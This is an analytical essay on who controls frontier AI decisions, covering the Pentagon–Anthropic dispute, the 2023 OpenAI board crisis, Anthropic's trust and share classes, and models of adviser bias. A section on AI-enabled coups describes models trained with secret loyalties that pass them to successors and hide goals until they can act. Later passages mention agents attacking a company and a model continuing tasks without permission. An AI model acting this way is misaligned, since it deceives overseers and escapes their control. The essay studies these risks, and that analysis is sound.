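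In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might compromise government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

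At 3:47 pm on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump posted an instruction to every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. In early March he issued formal designations under two procurement statutes. Anthropic had to sue twice because a different court reviews decisions under each statute.

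| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose conduct can create the risk | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Early ruling | For Anthropic, 26 March | Refused to suspend the designation, 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon by 2 to 1, 25 September |
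| Latest known position | Still in effect in late September | Request for rehearing pending on 20 November |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's entire written case was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The government's lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. They had also largely dropped a claim that Anthropic could access Claude through a back door after the Pentagon installed it. Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair hearing before acting. She also held that the designation was arbitrary and exceeded the statute. She rejected a claim that the government had breached the separation of powers, and said that the Pentagon remained free to choose its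 AI supplier.

The D.C. Circuit applied a broader statute, which covers the risk that any person may "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The judges didn't doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

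The two courts also emphasised different facts. Lin noted that the limits on military use existed only in the contract, and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon was using Claude. The D.C. Circuit stressed the restrictions that the company trains into the model. Both descriptions can be true, because a supplier may be unable to interfere with a model it has already delivered but still determine in training what the next version will refuse to do.

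The Pentagon can therefore remove Claude from its own systems and keep it out of contractors' work for the department, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling doesn't ban Anthropic from the rest of the government. The government also narrowed the ban on contractors when defending it in the California court, where its lawyers said defence contractors could still use Claude for other work, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

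Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to reconsider. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

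The episode supports parts of the case for a single decider and undermines others. The president and his secretary acted fast, but they announced the penalty before anyone had written down the reasons. They also weren't very coherent. Using the Defense Production Act would have implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, while the label they chose implied that it was a threat. After imposing the label, the Pentagon kept negotiating with the company and told it that "we are very close here". It was clear who was responsible, which helped Anthropic challenge the decision, although the main rulings took six and seven months.

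Hegseth's argument still deserves weight. He told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department, and many people who distrust him would agree that a private company should not decide how an elected government fights. He could have fully addressed that concern by refusing to buy from Anthropic, and nobody disputed his right to do so. The company had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The courts disagreed only about the additional penalties.

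### The executive's own mistakes

The previous section assumed a reviewer who approves 20 per cent of unsafe models. Real executives differ, and nobody knows in advance which kind a project will get. Suppose half are careful and approve 5 per cent of unsafe models, while the other half are lax and approve 35 per cent. The average is still 20 per cent, but a project with a single executive has an even chance of getting a lax one, who will keep making the same kind of mistake for as long as she holds the job. If three people drawn from the same pool decide by majority, the chance that all three are lax is one in eight. Even then, they would approve only about 28 per cent of unsafe models if they judge independently.

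Dismissing a bad executive would limit the damage, but somebody has to notice the pattern and have the power to act on it. Her subordinates are best placed to notice it, but an executive who chooses her own subordinates may not want the most perceptive ones.

Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin (2011) explain why in *Dictators and Their Viziers*. In their model, a ruler appoints a minister, and a challenger may then try to recruit the minister into a plot. A more competent minister is better at judging whether the challenger is strong or weak, and so whether betrayal would benefit him.

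Suppose, for illustration, that 30 per cent of challengers are strong. A plot with the minister's help succeeds if the challenger is strong and fails if he is weak. The minister gains 5 from a successful betrayal and loses 10 from a failed one. If he can't tell the two kinds of challenger apart, he can expect to lose by betraying the ruler:

0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 10 = −5.5

He therefore stays loyal. A minister who judges challengers correctly nine times out of ten is more dangerous to the ruler. When he judges a challenger to be strong, he is right 79 per cent of the time (0.27 / 0.34), and his expected gain from betrayal is now about 1.9. The ruler would fall to 27 per cent of challengers.

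The ruler will accept that risk only if competence is valuable enough in other ways. If half of all challengers were strong, the risk from the competent minister would rise to 45 per cent, while the incompetent one would still stay loyal. This fits Egorov and Sonin's conclusion that weak and vulnerable rulers are especially likely to prefer loyal mediocrities. In this example, the incompetent minister stays loyal because he can't tell when to switch sides, not because he is more devoted to the ruler.

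A chief executive or an elected president has less to fear than a dictator, who may lose his life along with his office, but the mechanism can work without violence. A head of safety with excellent judgement may also know best when the evidence is strong enough to turn the board against the chief executive. An insecure executive may therefore prefer someone less able, even though this makes it more likely that an unsafe AI model is released. The theoretical model shows only that this incentive can exist, not how often AI companies act on it.

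### AI-enabled coups

The need for competent people has always limited what a ruler can do, because those people might refuse or change sides. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this limit, even in established democracies. A ruler with AI staff might no longer have to choose between loyalty and competence, as rulers do in Egorov and Sonin's model.

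One argument starts from the fact that even dictators depend on others. They need soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going. If enough of these people refuse to cooperate, the ruler loses power, so one person never holds all the power.

The next step in the argument concerns AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and cyberattack, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or even billions of copies, if the systems use computing power as efficiently as the human brain. They could replace the people whose cooperation rulers have needed. This could help someone seize power in three ways.

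The first is singular loyalty, where AI systems openly put one leader's orders first. Forethought imagines a military that rushes to buy robot soldiers during a crisis. Their developers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority. When the two conflict, some of the robots carry out illegal orders, so a coup could follow even if no one was planning one when the military bought them.

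Secret loyalties are harder to guard against. A chief executive whose engineers are mostly obedient AI systems could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to her. That generation would build the same loyalty into its successors, one of which might eventually control military equipment. Researchers have shown on a small scale that a model can hide a goal until it has a chance to act on it. An inspector who knows less about AI than the project's developers might miss the hidden loyalty.

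The third danger is exclusive access to the most capable systems. Once AI can do AI research, a leading project could pull far ahead of its rivals, and its leaders could restrict the best models to themselves in the name of security. A small group might then design new weapons without employing people who could expose it, or hack the army's existing robots. It might not need to control many of them, since coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces stayed out. Exclusive access would also make the first two dangers worse, because the group could ask its AI systems how to install loyalties that others wouldn't detect.

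The danger would remain even if developers learned how to make AI do what they intend. That ability could also help someone plotting a coup, since developers could align a perfectly obedient system to one person. The authors also think a successful coup could be very hard to reverse. The new ruler could replace even the people who had helped, so later strikes or defections might have little effect.

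The most obvious objection is that nobody has AI of this kind. The authors agree that all three dangers require systems far more capable than those of 2025, and that the first two also require institutions to use them. They reply that safeguards need to be in place before the systems arrive. That seems reasonable for precautions that take little effort, such as deciding in advance what a military model should do with an illegal order. The argument is weaker for measures that would be burdensome now.

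Critics could also reply that armies are cautious and will test their machines, and that developers can train models to obey the law. Forethought expects both to happen to some extent, but worries that military competition will shorten the testing and that leaders will press for obedience. Officials are right that a soldier should normally obey an elected president, but American soldiers also have a duty to refuse plainly unlawful orders. A robot built only to obey would preserve the president's authority without that limit.

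The dispute with Anthropic is relevant because mass surveillance and autonomous weapons are two of the tools that worry the authors most, and a contract that restricts them is close to the rules they recommend. An official who opposes such restrictions isn't necessarily planning to abuse his power, but he may see them as a supplier's veto rather than a safeguard.

Another objection is that rival companies, or the rest of the government, would have their own advanced AI and could resist. This is probably the best reason to doubt that a coup would succeed. Forethought accepts that the risk is much higher with a single leading project and recommends that several independent groups have access to the best systems. However, sharing access brings back the unilateralist's curse, which common rules would reduce but not eliminate.

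A leader powerful enough to attempt a coup might also be able to cancel the safeguards. The paper concedes this but replies that a leader can't remove some of them alone, and that many people who would never plan a coup might still take an easy opportunity. The argument establishes a mechanism that deserves attention, but the paper gives no probability for any of these scenarios.

### Truman's order of 10 August 1945

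The danger discussed so far is that one person could push ahead when others would hold back. The early history of the atomic bomb includes the reverse case. On 25 July 1945 the US Army ordered its air commander in the Pacific to drop the first atomic bomb on one of four Japanese cities after about 3 August, and to deliver additional bombs as soon as they were ready. The order didn't require anyone to ask the president again. US forces bombed Nagasaki under the same order on 9 August, three days after Hiroshima.

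On 10 August General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, told General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, in a memorandum that another bomb would be ready to drop in the first suitable weather after 17 or 18 August. Marshall wrote on the memorandum that the bomb was not to be released over Japan "without express authority from the President". The same day, Truman told his cabinet that he had stopped the atomic bombing. Henry Wallace, his commerce secretary, wrote in his diary that Truman said the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible.

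The atomic bombing had been set to continue unless somebody stopped it, but Truman changed the default so that it would resume only if he personally ordered it. The Manhattan Project had been working to produce bombs quickly, and the army had standing orders to use them. Because Truman had authority over both, he could halt the bombing in a day. A committee of the officials involved might well have taken longer.

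The order had been in force for only a few days when Japan surrendered, so it is limited evidence of how durable such restraint is. The order also depended on Truman's judgement. On 14 August, before news of the surrender had reached Washington, he told British visitors that he might have to order an atomic attack on Tokyo.

Requiring the president's approval to use nuclear weapons restrained the generals in 1945, but today the president can also order a launch without anyone else's agreement. For an AI project, this case supports letting an executive halt a training run alone, provided that her consent isn't also enough to begin or resume one.

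## Whether boards, trusts and staff can overrule a chief executive

If an executive can halt a training run alone but needs approval to restart it, someone must have the power to refuse her. In a company, the board formally has that power. Shareholders elect the directors, who appoint the chief executive and can dismiss her by majority vote, normally without proving misconduct. Shareholders who want to remove her have to elect different directors. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so either its members elect the directors or the directors choose their own successors.

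This chain of control fails if the chief executive is a founder with most of the votes, because he chooses the directors who supervise him and can replace them if they resist. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to avoid this by letting a body without ordinary financial interests choose directors. Both companies are also public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh profit against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty.

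### Five days at OpenAI

In November 2023 a nonprofit with a six-member board controlled OpenAI's commercial subsidiary. Three of the directors worked at OpenAI: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and chair of the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher. The directors chose their own successors, and four votes were enough to dismiss Altman. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board.

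On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman in a video call and removed Brockman from the board. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. Brockman and three senior researchers resigned that evening.

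On Saturday OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff that the dismissal was not a response to malfeasance or to the company's financial, safety or security practices. Investors pressed for Altman's return, and on Sunday he came to the office to negotiate, but the talks failed. The board replaced Murati, who wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Within hours Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

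On Monday employees published a letter threatening to follow both men unless the directors reinstated them and resigned. About 500 employees signed at first, and eventually more than 700 of some 770 did. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

Late on Tuesday 21 November the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary. Altman initially stayed off the board and accepted an outside investigation.

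The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal, and OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, in March 2024. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board rather than to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also criticised the directors for acting quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. Altman rejoined the board the same month.

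### The evidence from Musk's lawsuit

More evidence emerged from a lawsuit filed in 2024 by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who had since left, accusing the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission. UNB reports that he also wanted the court to remove Altman. In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He had written the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Most of its supporting screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever had not checked some of the claims with the people involved, and he described the board's process as rushed and its members as inexperienced.

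The trial in spring 2026 showed that complaints about Altman were older than the crisis. Invezz's *Verdict delivered, cracks exposed* (2026) reports that Murati had criticised Altman's leadership in a 2022 memo, and that Musk's lawyers cited comments by eight witnesses who questioned Altman's honesty. Altman testified that he believed he was honest and trustworthy. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Toner and McCauley also testified about their decision to fire him. Some witnesses had reasons to dislike Altman, but Murati wrote her memo long before the crisis and the lawsuit.

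Control of OpenAI had been in dispute from the beginning. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk himself had pushed for a for-profit arm in 2017, on condition that he controlled it, and had left when the others refused. The most damaging document for OpenAI was Brockman's journal entry from November 2017. In it, he acknowledged that the founders could not credibly claim to be committed to a nonprofit if they planned to become a benefit corporation months later, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*.

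On 18 May 2026 the jury rejected Musk's claims after two hours, without ruling on their merits (Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). It found that he had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge followed it, as Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explains. No court has therefore decided whether Altman misled his board. Musk said he would appeal.

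### Why a valid power failed

Nobody seriously disputed that the directors could dismiss Altman. But they couldn't run the company without him, because most of OpenAI's value depended on people who could leave.

Microsoft's offer made leaving much easier. Suppose an employee values her job at an intact OpenAI at 100, and that this value falls in proportion to the share x of her colleagues who leave. If her best outside offer is worth 40, she leaves only if 100(1 − x) is below 40, that is, if she expects more than 60 per cent of her colleagues to go. An outside offer worth 90 lowers this threshold to 10 per cent. Microsoft made such an offer to everybody at once, and each employee could see from the growing list of signatures how many others were ready to go. Signing was also a smaller commitment than leaving, since nobody would have to move if the threat succeeded.

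Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. Investors were preparing to buy some of the employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis endangered the sale. No one can separate this motive from loyalty to Altman or anger at the board's behavior.

The directors had done little to win the staff over. They had prepared in secret, partly because they expected Altman to mobilise support if he found out. As a result, they had no successor who agreed with them and no explanation they were willing to publish beyond a single vague sentence. Employees had only that sentence to weigh against what they knew of Altman. Murati, the source of much of the directors' evidence, signed the letter against them.

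According to the staff letter, the directors had said that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. A charity could defend that position if it thought its own project had become dangerous. But if 700 people had resumed the same research at Microsoft, OpenAI's collapse would have achieved little, and the nonprofit would have had no say over the work.

The crisis is a single case, and the board was not trying to stop a particular model. Directors with documented evidence of a specific danger might keep the support of more staff. Dismissal is also an unusually drastic way to overrule an executive. If the board could instead block a single release, she would keep her job and her supporters would have less reason to revolt.

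### OpenAI since October 2025

OpenAI's current structure includes a power of that kind. The company reorganised on 28 October 2025, after the attorneys general of Delaware and California had examined its plans for more than a year. It had first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Instead, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the company, OpenAI Group, and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation has this power even though it owns only about a quarter of the company.

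The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require extra safeguards or halt a deployment, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, attends the company's board meetings and receives all the safety and security information that directors get, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports.

The conditions that the California Attorney General (2025) agreed with OpenAI also require the company's directors, on safety and security issues, to consider only its mission (that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity) and not shareholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring, considers this rule the most important of 20 concessions that the two states obtained. A director who votes for a costly delay doesn't have to defend it to investors. The rule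 is harder to enforce against a director who favours release, because she can argue that a richer OpenAI would do more for humanity.

The main weakness is that the two boards are nearly the same. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported that all the Foundation's directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board, and that they largely deferred to Altman, who is a member of both. Directors are unlikely to use their Foundation seats to overrule a decision they approved on the company's board. WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization* reported that Delaware required at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, to be off the company's board within a year. But the Foundation has eight directors, so up to six could still serve on both.

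The attorneys general are an outside check on OpenAI. The company must give them 21 days' notice before restricting the Foundation's powers, and they can go to court if it breaks the conditions. Foundation directors must report to them twice a year, and senior company officials must do so every quarter (*The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*). However, the conditions are part of an agreement that the parties could renegotiate. One critic told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure got in the way of a stock listing, he wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask for changes.

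On paper, this board is in a stronger position than the one that dismissed Altman, but the arrangements don't stop the staff from threatening to leave again.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic lets a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, choose most of its directors. The company created the trust in 2023 and planned to phase in the trust's powers so that it would elect a majority of the board within four years (Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*). The trust can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. It can only elect and remove directors, who might dismiss him (NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*).

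Anthropic's trust has five trustees, who choose their own successors. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs it, and the astrophysicist Chris Stubbs joined in October 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the trust still looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety.

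The trust's majority on Anthropic's board has been fragile. Anthropic announced earlier in 2026 that directors appointed by the trust now formed a majority, after Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. But *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of the trust's four seats was empty by 7 October. The vacancy left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, entitled to break a tie.

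Anthropic then rebuilt its share structure for its listing on the Nasdaq exchange, which took place on 19 November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
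| E | Employees other than the co-founders | On limited matters only | No |
| F | The seven co-founders, through a company called Founder LLC | 50.1% of the total on general matters, including the directors the trust doesn't elect | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |

Public investors can't outvote the founders or the trust. The founders decide by majority how to cast the Class F vote, so any four can determine it, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* explains. Amodei can't control the company's general votes on his own.

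Although the trust selects a majority of Anthropic's board, it can be sure of supplying only three of the four votes that a full board would need to dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. It elects three of the seven directors directly and nominates a fourth, who can't join or leave the board without the consent of the board's nominating committee, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. The founders are likely to control that committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on it, but Anthropic has used an exemption to include Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister (The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026)). The fourth vote would therefore have to come from someone acceptable to people close to him.

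The founders can also dissolve the trust if all seven agree and a majority of voting shareholders supports them, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that in a dispute over delaying a model by a couple of months, founders and employees could combine to neutralise the trustees. Mowshowitz interprets the filing the same way. OpenAI's staff and chief executive defeated its board in 2023 by threatening to leave, and a similar alliance at Anthropic could win by voting.

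The new rules are only partly a retreat from the original design. They protect the trust well against investors, but less well against the founders, whom it may most need to restrain. Under the original design, a large enough majority of shareholders could overrule the trustees, and the required majority would grow over time (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Now outside investors can't dissolve the trust unless all seven founders agree. If each founder agreed independently with probability 0.8, all seven would agree only 21 per cent of the time. But the founders have worked together for years and left OpenAI as a group, so their judgements are probably far from independent.

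A delay would also be expensive. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, and $69.8 billion of this falls due within a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That is roughly $190 million a day. But the company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before it raised more from the listing, so it could afford a delay of several months if its directors wanted one.

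On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to train and release models, and not to bend to business or political pressure (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). But Mowshowitz reads the filing as ruling out that Anthropic would slow down in general on its own. Both can be true if Anthropic would hold back a model it thought unsafe but otherwise keep up with its rivals. In that case, much depends on who judges whether a model is safe, and the trust has not yet publicly overruled management on such a judgment.

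Once most of Anthropic's founders have left, their special votes will lapse and directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which will make it harder for shareholders to replace the board quickly. The trust would then have much more influence in practice, but perhaps only after the company had made its most important decisions.

### Founder control at Meta and xAI

Meta has no comparable trust. Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, holds shares with ten votes each, while ordinary shares have one. In 2025 he owned roughly 13.6 per cent of the company but held about 61 per cent of the votes. Meta's directors can legally dismiss him, but he could replace them at the next board election.

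Other shareholders can raise an issue without being able to force a change. For years, Meta resisted activists' attempts to put children's safety on the agenda of its annual meetings. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle the matter, The Straits Times reports. The settlement came long after the decisions in question, so legal liability would be a poor substitute for a board if a model could cause irreversible harm.

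Musk's control of xAI is similar. The company began as a public benefit corporation but gave up that status by 2024, the year he sued OpenAI for departing from its mission. His rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in February 2026 and went public in June. According to The Straits Times, the listing concentrates power with Musk, whereas Anthropic divides power among seven people.

Founder control has one advantage for safety. A founder who wants to delay a model doesn't have to persuade investors who would rather have the revenue. This is part of why Anthropic adopted a version of founder control. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Anthropic's share structure with theirs. But founder control also protects a founder who wants to move quickly. At Meta and xAI, the only people inside the company who can reliably stop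 the founder are the staff who do the work.

### Staff as a check

Employees can refuse work, resign or speak out. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. The staff had no formal authority over that decision and did not need to resign in large numbers to influence it.

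Staff spoke out more recently in the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026. A letter can't bind a company, but it can show directors and the public that some people who know the work are concerned about speed. Altman endorsed a slower pace in September, but the letter may not have been what persuaded him, since several incidents had given him other reasons by then.

Speaking out can be costly for someone whose wealth depends on her employer. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to take back shares that departing employees had already earned if they refused to promise not to criticise the company. It dropped the threat after journalists revealed it.

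Even without such a threat, shares give employees a reason to dislike delay. NPR estimates that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold $232 billion in equity, an average of about $44 million each, though the distribution is surely uneven. If a pause reduced the share price by 10 per cent, the average employee would lose $4.4 million on paper. But Anthropic also let employees sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day of trading, and an employee who did so may now be rich enough to resign on principle.

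Automating research could further reduce employees' leverage. Suppose half of a project's researchers walk out. If people do all the work, output falls by half. If AI systems do 80 per cent of it and can continue without the researchers who left, output falls by only 10 per cent. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI. If that plan succeeds, each employee's refusal would be less of an obstacle.

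Automation may not reduce staff influence steadily. If the remaining human tasks hold up everything else, as choosing experiments or approving their results might, losing half the people who do them could still halve the output. Staff might even gain influence for a while, because it would take fewer of them to stop the project. That would end once AI systems could do those tasks too. A company that wants its staff to act as a check would need to give them some formal power before then, such as a right to take safety concerns directly to the board.

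### Do chief executives always race?

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 shows that it is too simple to assume, as much of the case for strong boards does, that a chief executive will press ahead unless somebody stops her. Competition, investors and her own shares all push her to press ahead, but in August the company put a major training run on hold over cyber risks. The 11-day halt and the decision to scrap the release of GPT-6.1 Astra followed in September.

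The published accounts attribute these decisions to OpenAI and do not identify a board vote or an order from Kolter's committee. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, an internal advisory group made recommendations, the chief executive or someone he designated made the final decision, and the board could reverse it. The 2026 rules keep the advisory group and some board oversight. Management therefore most likely made the decisions, perhaps on the advisory group's recommendation, and the board accepted them. Kolter's committee may have pressed for them in private.

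If that is right, the pauses are evidence that a chief executive can choose caution, but not that a board can impose it on him. They also came when caution was relatively attractive. OpenAI's agents had already attacked another company, and officials and the public were watching closely. A model that continues tasks without permission is also a commercial problem, since customers may not want to use it.

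A harder test would be a model that seemed to work well, had large orders waiting and worried only a few specialists. Altman might still hold it back. If he didn't, Kolter's committee would have the legal power to stop him, but it would need to learn of the specialists' concerns in time and keep the support of enough staff.

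## Advisers and the information that reaches the executive

Chief executives, presidents and board committees cannot act on a danger that nobody reports to them. Few of them could judge from the results of a cyberattack test whether a model is safe. They rely on people who can, and those people usually have their own views about what should happen.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed superior accepts an informed subordinate's recommendation. A more suspicious executive might ask the subordinate only for the facts and decide for herself, but this helps less than it seems to, because a subordinate who wants a different decision also has a reason to slant the facts.

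### How much a biased adviser can credibly say

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much of an adviser's information reaches the executive. In their model, the adviser knows the truth and the executive knows his bias, but she can't check what he tells her.

Suppose an executive must decide how freely to release a model, on a scale from 0 (keep it inside the company) to 1 (release it to everyone without restrictions). The right point depends on technical facts that only her adviser knows, and before hearing from him she considers every point equally likely to be right. He wants the decision to be 0.1 higher than she does. Each person's loss is the square of the distance between the decision and their own ideal, so being twice as far off is four times as bad.

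If the executive believed any number the adviser gave her, he would add 0.1 to the true one. She would expect this and subtract 0.1, so he would add 0.2, and so on until his numbers meant nothing. Vaguer messages can be credible because he could then lie only by a large amount, which would usually move the decision past the point he wants. At a bias of 0.1, at most two messages are credible: "be strict" when the right point is below 0.3, and "be permissive" when it is above. She responds to the first with 0.15 and to the second with 0.65, the middle of each range. If the right point is exactly 0.3, he wants 0.4, which is equally far from both decisions. Below 0.3 he prefers the strict decision and above it the permissive one, so he has no reason to lie.

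For a bias b, the largest possible number of credible messages is the largest whole number N for which

2N(N − 1)b < 1

An adviser with a bias of 0.05 can send up to three distinct messages. At a bias of 0.25 or more, the adviser always sends the same message, so the executive learns nothing from it.

The executive's expected loss is 0.083 with no advice and 0.031 with the two messages. The adviser's expected loss is 0.041, but it would be only 0.010 if he could commit to telling the truth. She would also do better to let him decide, since he would always miss her ideal by 0.1, for an expected loss of 0.010. Wouter Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that delegating often beats asking for advice when the adviser's bias is small compared with the executive's uncertainty.

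That is a reasonable argument for leaving technical decisions to technical people, but it depends on the executive knowing how biased they are. If she underestimates the bias, she may hand over a decision she should have kept. Crawford and Sobel's model also covers only a single piece of advice. An adviser who expects to be consulted again has a reputation to protect, but only if events eventually show whether he was right, and sometimes they don't, as when a release is blocked.

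### Opposed advisers

If the executive adds a second, equally well-informed adviser who wants the decision to be 0.1 lower than she does, each adviser can credibly make one admission against his own leaning. The permissive adviser can report that the right point is below 0.2, and the cautious one can report that it is above 0.8. If neither does so, she chooses 0.5. Her expected loss falls to 0.019, more than a third lower than with one adviser.

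Vijay Krishna and John Morgan (2001), in *A Model of Expertise*, found that consulting two advisers with opposite biases always helps, but adding a second adviser who leans the same way as the first never does. If opposed advisers can also rebut each other, the debate may bring out the whole truth. Both results assume that each adviser knows the facts, so a cautious official who has only the company's briefing can't correct it.

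### The order that Trump did not sign

The executive order on AI that President Trump was due to sign on 21 May 2026 shows how these problems can arise. It was a response to the hacking capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about AI-led attacks on the banking system, and a White House team spent months negotiating stronger oversight and consulting executives, according to a Wall Street Journal story carried by Mint.

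The team produced a mild document. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed a leaked draft, most of which told agencies to strengthen their own computer systems. Under the draft, developers could voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before passing them to other trusted partners. Cai, Haslett and Wendler (2026) reported in Politico's *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* that some companies wanted to cut the period to 14 days, but OpenAI's chief lobbyist supported the general approach.

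David Sacks, a venture capitalist who still had ties to the industry, had stopped being Trump's AI adviser in March but still co-chaired his council of science and technology advisers. Three senior officials briefed him on the draft AI safety order, and he indicated he could live with it, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*. On the evening of 20 May he began raising objections. The next morning he phoned Trump "unbeknownst to anybody, his own staff included", a senior White House official told Politico. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington.

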